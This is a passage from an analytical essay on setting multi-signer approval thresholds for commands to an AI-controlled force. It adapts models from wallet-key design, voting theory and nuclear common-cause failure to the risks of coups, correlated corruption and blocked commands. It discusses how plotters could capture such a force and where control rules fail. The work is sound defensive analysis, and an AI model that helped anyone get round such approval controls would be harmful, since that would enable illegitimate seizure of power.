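Both probabilities fall as the threshold rises. To get a simple formula for the best threshold, Ray and Saraswathi assume the curves *p* = 1 − *a*τ²/2 and *q* = 1 − *b*τ²/2, where τ is the fraction *m*/*n*. A low *a* means the owner keeps access even at high thresholds, and a high *b* means the attacker's chances drop quickly. The loss is smallest at τ\* = √((*b* − *a*)/(*ab*)). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, that is 0.77, slightly stricter than three-of-four.

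They conclude that better usability (a lower *a*) and better security (a higher *b*) both justify a higher threshold. Sah's formula gives the same result for usability. At R = 1,000, cutting *u* from 10% to 1% raises the best threshold from four to five. But the formula gives the opposite result for security, since cutting *c* from 2% to 0.1% lowers the best threshold from four to three.

The best threshold depends on how much of the expected attack loss one more required key removes. Ray and Saraswathi instead argue that better security reduces this loss, so the owner can accept a high threshold. That doesn't explain their result, because better security also reduces the loss at low thresholds. With their curves, a higher *b* makes each increase in the threshold more effective against the attacker, whereas in the binomial calculation, a lower *c* leaves less risk for another signature to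 remove. Vetting officials more carefully lowers each person's *c*, so the binomial answer is more relevant for a panel of officials.

Ray and Saraswathi's model also treats all rules with the same *m*/*n* as equivalent, though they acknowledge that such rules may differ in practice. In the binomial model, such rules differ greatly, as two-of-three and four-of-six do. The best fraction also depends on *n* unless R is exactly 1.

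*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* also assumes that the owner's access and the attacker's access are independent. When a reader objected to this on a web forum, its authors agreed that strictly speaking they are not. For instance, a single theft can take a key from the owner and give it to the attacker. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, the best τ is 0.77 under independence, 0.76 if the two kinds of access overlap as little as possible, and 0.89 if they overlap as much as possible. The expression R × A + B avoids this particular problem because it adds up losses from separate commands, and an expected total doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated.

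Ray and Saraswathi then let the threshold change with time. In their example, a company's three top executives hold keys under a two-of-three rule. After a year without a transaction one key is enough, and after five years the chairman can spend the money alone, in case all three executives have died in a plane crash. They model the decay by multiplying *p* by e^(−λ*t*) and *q* by e^(−γ*t*), where λ and γ are the rates at which the owner and the attacker lose access. The part of the loss that depends on the threshold is then

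V e^(−λ*t*) × (½*pq* e^(−γ*t*) − *p*).

The owner's decay multiplies everything in the brackets equally, so at any given moment the best threshold depends on the attacker's decay but not the owner's. As the attacker becomes less of a threat, the threshold should fall, and if the attacker never loses access, it should stay constant, as Ray and Saraswathi also find. They then consider an attacker whose access grows, for example because frequent use exposes the keys. They state that the threshold should still fall unless the attacker gains access faster than the owner loses it. But their formula implies that it should rise whenever the attacker gains access at all, because growth in *q* increases the weight of the attack term and the owner's decay still cancels.

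The cancellation comes from assuming that lost keys reduce the owner's access by the same proportion at every threshold. But losing one key of three makes a three-of-three rule impossible to meet, while a one-of-three rule still works. The binomial model accounts for this difference, and it shows that growing unavailability can be enough to justify a lower threshold. At R = 1,000, the best rule for seven signers drops from four to three if *u* rises from 10% to 50%. So there is a case for thresholds that fall over time, but a government would need to use them carefully, because they reward anyone who can keep the signers out of contact until the threshold falls.

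### When a seizure of power has no price

The obvious objection to R is that a permanent seizure of power has no finite dollar value. Valuing it at five trillion dollars equates it with five million blocked relief flights, and many people would say that no number of blocked flights is as bad.

An infinite R doesn't produce a sensible threshold, however. The formula then requires unanimity, and each added signer makes wrongful approval rarer, so the best panel grows until it approves nothing. Not building the AI force would be simpler, and has a loss of 1, because it gives up the benefit of every proper command but allows no improper ones. In the running example, seven-of-seven beats it only if R is below ((1 − *u*)/*c*)⁷ = 45⁷, or about 374 billion. Someone who thinks R is infinite should oppose giving AI systems that power at all. Anyone willing to accept some risk of a coup in return for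 the benefits is assuming a finite R.

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, reach a similar conclusion about voting. They consider what share of a group's members a citizen would want to require for a decision. A larger share reduces the harm that others can do to the citizen but makes agreement harder to reach, and the citizen picks the share that minimizes the combined loss from both. For decisions that could do severe harm, such as confiscating property, they argue that the citizen may accept only a rule close to unanimity and may otherwise prefer that the group not have the power. They also describe a loss that B leaves out, which arises under unanimity because each member's agreement is essential and each can hold out for a large share of the benefit. An official whose signature is indispensable could likewise demand favours for it.

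Alternatively, one can cap one risk and minimise the other. For a given *n*, the best choice is then the smallest threshold that keeps A(*m*) under the cap, as in the earlier search for a rule that met two targets. With seven signers, a cap of one in 100,000 gives four-of-seven, and a cap of one in a million gives five-of-seven.

American nuclear weapons follow this approach. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. The department separately addresses reliability, meaning whether the weapon works when the president orders its use. Designers may trade optional safety features against performance, but every warhead has to meet the caps. Engineers can support such low probabilities with physical barriers that keep stray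 electricity away from the detonators. No equivalent barrier prevents an official from wrongly approving a command, so a government could write a one-in-a-billion cap into law without being able to show that any panel met it.

A cap also needs a stated period. The nuclear limits apply to a weapon's lifetime or to a single accident, whereas A(*m*) is a probability per improper command. If plotters could submit a hundred such commands in a decade, each with an independent chance of success, a limit of one in a million per command would allow a risk of about one in 10,000 over the decade.

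A small change in a cap can also have a large effect. A cap of six in a million allows four-of-seven, but a cap of five in a million requires five-of-seven, which blocks more than nine times as many proper commands. Choosing a cap also implies a judgment about R, even if nobody states it, because five-of-seven is a better choice than four-of-seven only if R is above about 4,400. A legislature that cannot agree on how harmful a coup would be may still be able to agree on a cap, but it should calculate the range of R that its choice implies and check that its members can accept it.

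## Signers who are lost to their own side and captured by the other

The calculations so far treat a signer's corruption and unavailability separately, but one event can cause both. In August 1991, Soviet officials attempting a coup held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his Crimean dacha for three days. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* relays an account that they also seized the briefcase containing the nuclear release codes. It raises the possibility that the plotters could have launched an attack, which would have been a wrongful approval, and the possibility that the Soviet deterrent was paralysed, which would have been a blocked command.

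The briefcase may not have mattered much. According to The Moscow Times, an investigator named Stepankov concluded that it was nonessential because the top generals of the army and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces. US senator Sam Nunn discussed the episode with Gorbachev that September and was not reassured. The National Security Archive (2021) published a record of their conversation.

### Four states for each signer

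Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, puts each of an owner's keys in one of four states, which carry over to officials:

| State of the key | Who can use it | Equivalent for a signer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Only the owner | Free and loyal |
| Lost | Nobody | Killed or unreachable |
| Leaked | Owner and attacker | Secretly colluding, but still approving proper commands |
| Stolen | Only the attacker | Seized and coerced, or replaced by a plotter |

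A signer's corruption probability *c* is then the probability of leak plus that of theft, and the unavailability probability *u* is the probability of loss plus that of theft. Schneier (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, notes that the four states apply to accounts and many other things as well as keys, and suggests estimating how often one state turns into another. For example, a signer's death is a loss while the seat stays empty, but it becomes a theft if the plotters choose the successor.

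In the running example, *c* is 2% and *u* is 10%. Suppose half of the corruption comes from seizure, so theft is 1%, leak 1% and loss 9%. If corruption and absence are drawn separately, the chance of wrongful approval and blocked commands at the same moment under a four-of-seven rule is one in 69 million. With the four states, it is one in 1.4 million, about 50 times higher. If all the corruption came from seizure, plotters who could get an improper command approved could always block proper ones too, because seizing four of the seven signers leaves the government with at most three. Most blocked commands would still come from ordinary losses, without any wrongful approval.

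### Why one key can be better than two

Eyal counts a rule as successful if the owner can meet it and the attacker cannot. If both can meet it, Eyal counts the rule as a failure, because a thief would pay almost the whole value of the bitcoin in fees to get a transaction through first. For AI forces, the equivalent is two groups giving them conflicting orders.

Two keys have 16 possible combinations of states. No rule works in the nine that have no safe key, because the attacker then holds every key the owner holds and can do anything the owner can. The table groups the combinations, assuming each key has a 2% chance of being lost, a 2% chance of being leaked and a 1% chance of being stolen, which leaves a 95% chance that it is safe.

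| The two keys | Probability | Both required | Either is enough | Key 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0.9025 | Works | Works | Works |
| One safe, one lost | 0.0380 | Blocked | Works | Works half the time |
| One safe, one leaked | 0.0380 | Works | Wrongful approval | Works half the time |
| One safe, one stolen | 0.0190 | Blocked | Wrongful approval | Works half the time |
| Neither safe | 0.0025 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

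Adding up the cases that work gives 94.05% for each of the two-key rules and 95% for a single key with the other ignored. The general condition comes from the middle three rows. Requiring both keys fails in all the loss and theft cases, while relying on one key fails in half of the loss, leak and theft cases. One key is therefore better than requiring both if

(loss + leak + theft)/2 < loss + theft, or leak − loss < theft.

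By the same comparison, one key beats the either-key rule when loss − leak < theft. So one key beats both two-key rules whenever the loss and leak probabilities differ by less than the theft probability.

This result depends on counting all failures equally. A single stolen key blocks the owner and admits the attacker, but Eyal counts that as one failure, the same as a lockout alone. If a wrongful approval is more than about a third worse than a blocked command, requiring both keys becomes the best choice in this example. It raises the chance of a blocked command but lowers the chance of a wrongful approval from 3% to 0.09%, because the attacker now needs both keys.

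### Searching every possible rule

An m-of-n rule is one way of combining keys. Another rule could accept either key 1 alone or keys 2 and 3 together. Eyal considered every rule under which adding a key to an accepted set never causes it to be rejected. He checked all 18 such rules for three keys, all 166 for four and all 7,579 for five. For larger sets he used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of rules and keeps the better ones.

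With three keys, requiring two is best over a wide range of probabilities in which losses and leaks are about equally common. Requiring only one is best when losses are much more common, and requiring all three is best when leaks are much more common.

When theft is the only fault, adding a key to an odd number of keys doesn't help. With a theft probability of 1%, the best rules fail this often:

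| Keys | Best rule | Fails about one time in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | One key, ignoring any second | 100 |
| 3 or 4 | Two of three, ignoring any fourth | 3,400 |
| 5 or 6 | Three of five, ignoring any sixth | 100,000 |
| 7 | Four of seven | 2.9 million |

Every key belongs to exactly one side in this case, so the keys can split evenly only if there is an even number of them. If four keys split two against two, both sides can act under a two-of-four threshold, and neither can under three-of-four. Eyal counts both outcomes as failures.

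As with the groups of computers described earlier, having more keys can make up for each key being less reliable. Eyal compares three keys, each with a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of theft, with seven keys whose chance of loss is 3%, and describes the larger set as better by an order of magnitude. The improvement is about 33-fold with a three-of-seven rule. If the seven keys instead have a 3% chance of theft and a 1% chance of loss, the improvement is about 15-fold with a four-of-seven rule.

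### A chair with two votes

With four keys and some theft, the best rule is often lopsided. When loss and leak are similar and below 1%, and theft is 1% or 2%, Eyal finds that the best rule is

(1 and 2 and 3) or (1 and 4) or (2 and 4) or (3 and 4).

This amounts to giving key 4 two votes and the others one each, and requiring three of the five votes. It works because it settles two-against-two splits in favour of whoever holds key 4. With loss and leak at 0.5% each and theft at 1%, it fails 0.10% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the best m-of-4 rule.

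But if the four keys are equally reliable, the lopsided rule is exactly as good as two-of-three with the fourth key unused. Multiplying out the probabilities gives the same total for both, whatever the chances of loss, leak and theft. A panel of four similar officials therefore gains nothing by giving one of them a second vote.

Giving one signer an extra vote helps when that signer is harder to capture than the others. If theft is the only fault, with a probability of 1% for the chair and 5% for each of the other three panel members, the rule that gives the chair two votes fails 0.16% of the time. Two-of-three, using the chair and two others, fails 0.35% of the time, and two-of-four and three-of-four each fail 0.86% of the time.

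Older research on committees explains when this happens. A stolen key is like a wrong vote on a committee, so the theft-only problem is the same as pooling the votes of fallible experts. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that independent experts' votes should be weighted in proportion to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the expert's chance of being right. In one example, two experts are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the better experts gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority gives 87.7%. Letting the two better experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decide when they don't, gives 92.7%.

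*Between the expert and majority rules*, by Berend and Sapir, lists only three weighted rules that can be best for a group of four: one member decides, two of three decide, or one member has two votes and the rest have one. Their condition for the third rule implies that, if the three ordinary signers each have a 5% chance of capture, giving the chair a second vote is best when the chair's chance of capture is between 0.015% and 5%. Below 0.015%, the chair should decide alone.

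### Choosing different kinds of signer

Eyal also asks whether an owner should mix keys with different weaknesses. Each key in this comparison has a total fault probability of 10%. For a "mixed" key, this consists of a 5% probability of loss and a 5% probability of leak.

| Three keys | Best rule | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three that only get lost | Any one | 0.10% |
| Three that only leak | All three | 0.10% |
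| Two that only get lost, one that only leaks | Either of the first two | 1.00% |
| Three mixed | Any two | 1.45% |
| Two mixed, one that only leaks | The leaky key and either other | 1.22% |
| Two mixed, one that only gets lost | That key alone, or the other two | 1.22% |
| Three that only get stolen | Any two | 2.80% |

If two keys can only be lost, or can only be leaked, the third should have the same weakness, because the approval rule then has to guard against only that one. If the first two can each be lost or leaked, a third key that can fail in only one of these ways helps. If it is never lost, the rule can require it without adding any risk of lockout, and if it never leaks, the rule can safely let it approve a command alone.

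In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) extend the search to as many as 12 keys and find that even unreliable keys can be useful. If two good keys each have a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of leaking, the best rule fails 2% of the time. Adding two keys that are never lost but each leak 30% of the time, and requiring both of them plus either good key, cuts the failure rate to about 0.2%. A government could likewise require two duty officers to countersign a minister's order even if it didn't trust them much. But if each officer were unreachable 10% of the time, the rule would block at least 19% of proper commands.

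Officials who never fail in one direction are probably rare. This is particularly dangerous for rules that let one supposedly incorruptible signer approve a command alone. If that signer's corruption probability is one in a thousand instead of zero, wrongful approvals will be at least that common, however good the rest of the panel is.

### When a wrongful approval is much worse

Eyal's failure probability gives a coup the same weight as a missed command. According to Shapley and Grofman, when one option deserves extra caution, the group should require a larger weighted majority but leave the individual weights alone. The same approach gives a rule for signers who differ in both *c* and *u*, using the cost ratio R. The AI system should act if the approvals it has received are at least R times as likely for a proper command as for an improper one. Each approval multiplies that likelihood ratio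 by (1 − *u*ᵢ)/*c*ᵢ, and each missing approval multiplies it by *u*ᵢ/(1 − *c*ᵢ). Taking logarithms turns this into a points system:

points for signer *i* = ln[(1 − *u*ᵢ)(1 − *c*ᵢ)/(*u*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)]

points needed = ln R + the sum of ln((1 − *c*ᵢ)/*u*ᵢ) over all signers.

If all the signers are alike, dividing the second line by the first gives Sah's formula.

In the earlier panel, six signers have a *c* of 1% and the seventh has 8%. If *u* is 10% for everyone, the six get 6.8 points each and the seventh gets 4.6. At R = 1,000, a command needs 22.9 points. Any four signers have enough and no three do, so the best rule is ordinary four-of-seven. At R = 10,000, a command needs 25.2 points. Four of the six have 27.2, but three of them plus the seventh have only 25.0. The best rule is therefore four of the six, and the seventh signer's approval never makes a difference.

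When R is high, an even number of signers is also no longer a disadvantage. If theft is the only fault, with a 1% chance per signer, and R = 1,000, the lowest value of R × A + B is 0.031 with three signers, 0.0046 with four, 0.0010 with five and 0.00017 with six. The fourth signer now helps because a two-against-two split under three-of-four only blocks a command, which is the less serious failure.

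The overlap between the two failures also matters less. Counting a simultaneous wrongful approval and blocked command as one failure lowers the total by at most A, and the coup term is many times larger than A. The designer must still include seizures in both *c* and *u*. The overlap does matter if the combination is worse than a wrongful approval alone. For example, a government that cannot order its AI forces to stand down during a coup may lose its chance to reverse the coup. A lower threshold for orders that only halt those forces would reduce this danger, but plotters could also use it to halt the defenders.

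A waiting period that gives signers time to object could also help. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies interactive rules, such as a bank emailing a customer about a transfer and allowing time to cancel it. Mouallem and Eyal prove that such exchanges add no security when messages can be delayed without limit, so a waiting period is of little use if plotters can cut off the signers who would object.

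All these results depend on probabilities that nobody has measured well, even for keys. Eyal calls for user studies of how often people lose keys or let them leak. Mouallem and Eyal prove that for any two different sensible rules, each does better than the other in some situation, so the choice between them always depends on such estimates. Eyal also assumes that keys fail independently and leaves correlation to future work, giving the example of two employees who defect together. Independence is especially doubtful for seizures, since plotters who arrest one signer have good reason to arrest others at the same time.

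## When one cause disables or captures several signers

Besides being arrested together, signers can die in the same crash or trust the same tampered software, and a thief who breaks into one office can take every key in it. Nuclear engineers met this problem early because power plants rely on back-up pumps and generators. *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* (Kelly and Hemphill, 1988) explains that failures with a shared cause turned out to dominate the risk. Engineers have since developed several models of these failures. All of them can be applied to signers, but they can give very different best thresholds.

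### Signers who failed together

In March 2022, thieves took about $600 million in cryptocurrency from the Ronin Network, which served the online game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine validators, the computers that sign transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, held the keys to four of them. A single break-in at Sky Mavis gave the thieves those four keys and, through an old permission the company had never cancelled, the fifth signature they needed.

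The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, although several people had to approve transfers from the wallet that was robbed. Attackers had tampered with the web interface that the signers used to view transactions. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. An extra signer using the same interface would have seen the same false information.

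Even signers who look different may depend on the same part. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for staff at the American nuclear regulator, mentions a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah power plant. Some of the plant's back-up water pumps had electric motors and others had steam turbines, so that one fault would be less likely to stop both kinds. But both kinds contained pump packing, and it failed in both.

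Signers can also become unavailable together. On 10 April 2010, a Polish air force plane crashed near Smolensk in Russia, killing all 96 people on board, including President Lech Kaczyński, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy, air force and special forces. In June 2025, Israeli strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the commander of its Revolutionary Guards and several other senior officers within hours. Strikes in 2026 again killed several commanders at once. Strikes like these are deliberate, so their probability depends on what an attacker hopes to gain, which none of the models below includes.

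These cases are well known because they went so badly. They prove that joint failures happen, but they can't tell a designer how often.

### One cause that strikes everyone

The simplest model splits each signer's corruption probability *c* into two parts. A share *g* comes from a cause that strikes all the signers at once, and the rest comes from causes that strike one signer at a time. Engineers call *g* the beta factor. The Bybit theft fits this model well, since the false interface deceived everyone who relied on it. (Those signers were honest, but the wallet counted their approvals anyway.)

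The shared cause strikes with probability *gc* and produces a wrongful approval whatever the threshold. If it doesn't strike, the ordinary binomial calculation applies, so

A(*m*) = *gc* + (1 − *gc*) × A₀(*m*),

where A₀(*m*) is the binomial result when each signer has a corruption probability of (*c* − *gc*)/(1 − *gc*). In the running example, *c* is 0.02. If *g* is 0.1, the shared cause has a probability of 0.002, and each signer's separate causes have a probability of about 0.018. A(*m*) therefore cannot fall below 0.002, or one in 500, even if all seven signers must approve. Under four-of-seven it is 0.0020035, nearly 400 times the 0.0000053 that the binomial formula gives for independent signers.

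The floor is the same for every threshold, so it has little effect on which one is best. At R = 1,000 the best threshold is still four. But the floor can make every threshold worse than not building the AI force. In this case it adds R × *gc* = 2 to the expected loss, while the expected loss without the force is only 1. With these numbers, the force is worth having only if R is below about 500.

At the earlier dollar figures, letting every improper command succeed would cost $100 billion a year on average, so a floor of 0.002 costs $200 million a year. The five-of-nine panel that looked cheapest had an expected loss of $127,000 when signers were assumed to be independent. Cutting *g* from 0.10 to 0.09 would save $20 million a year, enough to pay for 200 more signers at $100,000 each. Hiring those signers would save almost nothing, because the shared cause would affect them too.

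Engineers without failure records have used scorecards to estimate *g*. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes one that grades a system on eight features, including physical separation, testing and safety culture. Adding up the points and dividing by a constant gives a beta factor between 0.001 for the best grades and 0.3 for the worst. For software, where back-ups often run identical code, Shorthill and colleagues raise the upper limit to 0.999.

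With *c* at 2%, the hardware range alone would put the floor anywhere from one in 50,000 to one in 167. The floor also depends on how the scores are combined. A rival method gives each of 19 defences a score between zero and one, with lower scores for stronger defences, and multiplies the scores. Shorthill and colleagues point out that one good score of 0.1 and eighteen terrible scores of 0.99 would multiply to 0.083, as if the system were fairly well protected. Nobody has calibrated either kind of scorecard for officials.

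### A shock that captures some of the signers

Many shared causes affect only some signers. A popular general might ask all seven to support a coup and win over only a few. The *binomial failure rate* model covers such cases. Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, describes a system hit by random shocks. Each shock can make several components fail, and every component has the same probability of failing. Components can also fail individually without a shock.

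Let *s* be the probability of a shock and *h* the probability that a shock captures a given signer. The chance that a shock occurs and captures exactly *k* signers is then

*s* × C(*n*, *k*) × *h*ᵏ × (1 − *h*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose *s* is 0.8% and *h* is one half. Shocks then account for 0.4 percentage points of each signer's 2% corruption probability, and separate causes account for the other 1.6. Half of the shocks capture at least four of the seven signers, so A is about 0.004 under four-of-seven. Only one shock in 128 captures all seven. Including signers already corrupted by separate causes, A is 0.00007 under seven-of-seven. In this model a higher threshold still helps, though much less than under independence.

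The model described rare disasters poorly. Kvam (1993), in *Computational problems with binomial failure rate model and incomplete common cause failure*, explains that some systems survive frequent minor shocks but can also suffer a rare one that is likely to destroy every component. A single value of *h* can't describe both. According to Kelly and Hemphill, Atwood found that the model underestimated the probability of losing all the components, and added a second type of shock, called lethal, that always destroys them all. For a panel of signers, the lethal shock again sets a floor under the chance of wrongful approval. If its probability were only one in 10,000, it would more than double that chance under seven-of-seven.

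Kvam also argues that *s* and *h* need not depend on the size of the group. If that holds for officials, experience with panels of five could help predict how a panel of nine would behave. But it might not hold, because plotters who need more accomplices may try harder to recruit them.

### Counting how many fail at a time

A designer with good records doesn't have to assume a particular kind of shock. The *alpha-factor* model, which the NRC uses in its models of power plants, starts by sorting failure events by the number of components each disabled. The alpha factor α*ₖ* is the fraction of events that disabled exactly *k* components.

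Here is an invented example. Suppose a government has records of 100 corruption cases on three-person panels. One official was involved in 95 of them, two in four, and all three in one. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. NRC's formulas, which assume that engineers test components at staggered times, turn these fractions into probabilities. With *c* = 0.02:

- A given official is corrupted alone with probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019.
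- A given pair is corrupted together, without the third official, with probability ½ × 0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The half is there because each official belongs to two pairs.
- One cause corrupts all three with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.

Under a two-of-three rule, plotters can succeed if two signers are corrupted separately, if one cause corrupts a pair, or if one cause corrupts all three. There are three possible pairs, so A is about 3 × 0.019² + 3 × 0.0004 + 0.0002, or 0.0025. That is about twice the result for independent signers.

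The *multiple-Greek-letter* model expresses the same information as a chain of conditional probabilities. In this example, the chance that whatever corrupted one official also corrupted at least one colleague is β, or 0.05. If it did, the chance that it also corrupted the third official is γ, or 0.2. Adding a fourth official would require another fraction, δ. For seven signers, this model and the alpha-factor model each require six fractions in addition to *c*. Both can represent any pattern of joint failure among interchangeable signers if there are records from which to estimate the fractions.

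The nuclear industry has those records, but they contain fewer joint failures than they used to. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that joint failures at American nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. Only two of the failures in the later period disabled a whole group of components. This is good for safety, but they warn that the fractions will become increasingly hard to estimate.

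They also found that the fractions depend heavily on the cause. For one type of failure in pairs of motor-driven pumps, the estimated share of events that disable both pumps is 1.1% overall but 3.5% for environmental causes. A government would probably find similar differences between bribery and a threat to the whole panel, for example. In *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*, O'Connor and Mosleh say the alpha-factor model rests on an empirical ratio between independent and joint failures. Applying that ratio to a new system assumes that both systems have the same mix of causes. This may be close enough to true for pumps of the same type in similar plants, but there is much less reason to expect it to be true for a cabinet and a panel of generals.

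### A corruption probability that changes with the situation

The *beta-binomial* model lets *c* vary from one situation to another instead of adding shocks. Few signers might join a plot in quiet times, but many might under a popular strongman or during a civil war. Within any one situation the signers fail independently. But a designer who doesn't know which situation will arise should expect corruption to cluster, because finding one corrupt signer is evidence that *c* is high. *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software* (Nicola and Goyal, 1990) proposed the same distribution for systems that run several versions of a program in case one version is wrong.

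The model assumes that *c* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average value of *c* is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The probability that exactly *k* of *n* signers are corrupt is

C(*n*, *k*) × [*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1)] × [*b*(*b* + 1)…(*b* + *n* − *k* − 1)] / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)…(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1)],

where an empty bracket counts as 1. The *pairwise correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly one signer's corruption goes with another's, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. In this model it equals 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

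Setting *a* = 0.18 and *b* = 8.82 gives an average *c* of 0.02 and a ρ of 0.1. The corruption probability is below 1% in more than two thirds of situations but above 10% in about one in 18, and those situations above 10% produce nearly all the wrongful approvals. A is 0.0019 under four-of-seven and 0.000006 under seven-of-seven.

### The same correlation with different best thresholds

The shared-cause example has a ρ of 0.098, and so does the partial-shock example. The beta-binomial example has a ρ of 0.1. All three have a *c* of 2%. A designer who knew only these two numbers could hardly tell the models apart, but they give very different probabilities of wrongful approval:

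| Rule | Independent | Shared cause | Partial shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.00026 | 0.0022 | 0.0064 | 0.0074 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0000053 | 0.0020 | 0.0041 | 0.0019 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.000000065 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 | 0.00041 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00000000044 | 0.0020 | 0.00054 | 0.000067 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0000000000013 | 0.0020 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

The shared-cause and beta-binomial models nearly agree about four-of-seven. For seven-of-seven, the shared-cause figure is about 330 times higher.

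Correlation describes pairs, which is why it can't settle the matter. Lenders face the same problem with borrowers who default together, and *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) gives the relation between ρ and the chance that two of them fail. For signers, the chance that two given signers are both corrupt is

*c*² + ρ*c*(1 − *c*).

If each signer has a 2% chance of being corrupt (*c* = 0.02) and the correlation between any two signers is ρ = 0.1, the probability that two given signers are both corrupt is *c*² + ρ*c*(1 − *c*) = 0.00236, about six times the figure for independent signers. Finding that one is corrupt raises the chance that the other is corrupt from 2% to about 12%. The formula covers only pairs, so it does not determine the chance that a third signer is also corrupt.

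Suppose an investigator checks the signers one at a time and finds that every signer so far is corrupt. The chance that the next one is corrupt depends on the model:

| Corrupt signers found so far | Shared cause | Partial shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 86% | 45% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 51% | 27% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 51% | 41% |

In a model where a shared cause corrupts every signer, two corrupt signers are strong evidence that the rest are corrupt too. In the beta-binomial model, they only suggest that the signers' shared probability of corruption is high, and a sixth or seventh signer may well be honest. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, by Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, builds distributions for correlated outcomes from conditional probabilities and correlations like these. It derives the beta-binomial from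 a strong symmetry assumption about them, and other assumptions produce other distributions.

Describing how many of seven interchangeable signers are corrupt takes eight probabilities, one for each number from zero to seven. They must add up to 1, and fixing *c* and ρ imposes two more conditions, so a designer still has five left to choose. At one extreme, there might never be more than two corrupt signers at once, and a three-of-seven rule would never fail. At the other, exactly four signers might be corrupt whenever more than one is. With the *c* and ρ from the beta-binomial example, A under four-of-seven can be anything from 0 to 0.0083.

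Putting the models into R × A + B, with R = 1,000 and independent absences for now, gives these expected losses:

| Rule | Independent | Shared cause | Partial shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.26 | 2.19 | 6.43 | 7.44 |
| 4 of 7 | **0.0081** | **2.01** | 4.15 | 1.90 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.026 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 0.44 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.15 | 2.15 | 0.69 | **0.22** |
| 7 of 7 | 0.52 | 2.52 | **0.59** | 0.53 |

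The best threshold is four with a shared cause, seven with a partial shock and six with the beta-binomial. If no more than two signers were ever corrupt together, it would be three. So even a government that measured *c* and ρ perfectly couldn't choose a threshold without also knowing how corruption clusters, especially how often all but one or two signers are corrupt.

Whether the AI force is worth building at all also depends on the model. Going without it has a loss of 1, so the force is worth building only if its loss is lower. Under the shared-cause model, no threshold brings the loss below 1. Under the beta-binomial model, a threshold of five or more does, and under the partial-shock model, only a threshold of six or seven does.

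Six-of-seven is the safer choice for a designer who can't tell which model is right. It is at most 0.15 worse than the best rule in every column, while four-of-seven is 1.7 worse under the beta-binomial model and 3.6 worse under the partial-shock model. At R = 1,000, doubt about clustering therefore favours a higher threshold than the one that is best if signers fail independently. A much lower R would weaken this argument, because blocked commands would count for more.

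Engineers' own estimates have shown similar disagreements. Because real data were scarce, Kelly and Hemphill generated artificial failure records with known probabilities and tested how well each method recovered them. The beta-factor method was conservative, sometimes overestimating the probability of joint failure by several orders of magnitude. They write that it is valid for two components and adequate for three, but that its overestimates grow with the size of the group. The binomial failure rate estimates were best when joint failures were extremely rare, but they could be too low if the failures didn't follow that model. When the records contained failures of every size, counting the failures of each size worked best.

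The beta factor remains attractive because experts have to estimate only one number. NRC says that it has largely dropped out of plant operators' risk models, though it may still be useful where information about joint failures is limited. A government setting up its first approval panel is in that position. However, the beta factor's pessimism doesn't lead to a cautious threshold, because assuming that every joint failure affects the whole panel leaves almost no reason to require a fifth or sixth approval.

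### Why adding signers stops helping

Shared causes end the exponential gains that come from adding independent signers. In the shared-cause example, A stays at one in 500 however many signers are added. In the beta-binomial example, with a threshold of half the signers, A levels off at about one in 8,500. That is the chance of a situation so bad that more than half of all possible signers would be corrupt.

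Records of computer failures show the same levelling off. *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems* (Nath, Yu and colleagues, 2006) studied three sets of machines, including PlanetLab, a research network that averaged 277 machines in the data. In the first half of 2004, four events each disabled more than 35 PlanetLab machines within minutes. Storage systems guard against such losses by splitting a file into *n* fragments on different machines so that any *m* of them can restore it. If too few fragments are available, the file can't be read, just as a command is blocked when too few signers are available.

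Nath and colleagues found that, for systems needing half the fragments, even doubling or tripling *n* brought little improvement after a certain point. They traced this levelling off to the mixture of small and large joint failures. It disappeared from their calculations when they assumed that every joint failure was the same size. Designs based on that assumption either used 2.4 times the necessary resources or missed their availability target by a factor of 100.

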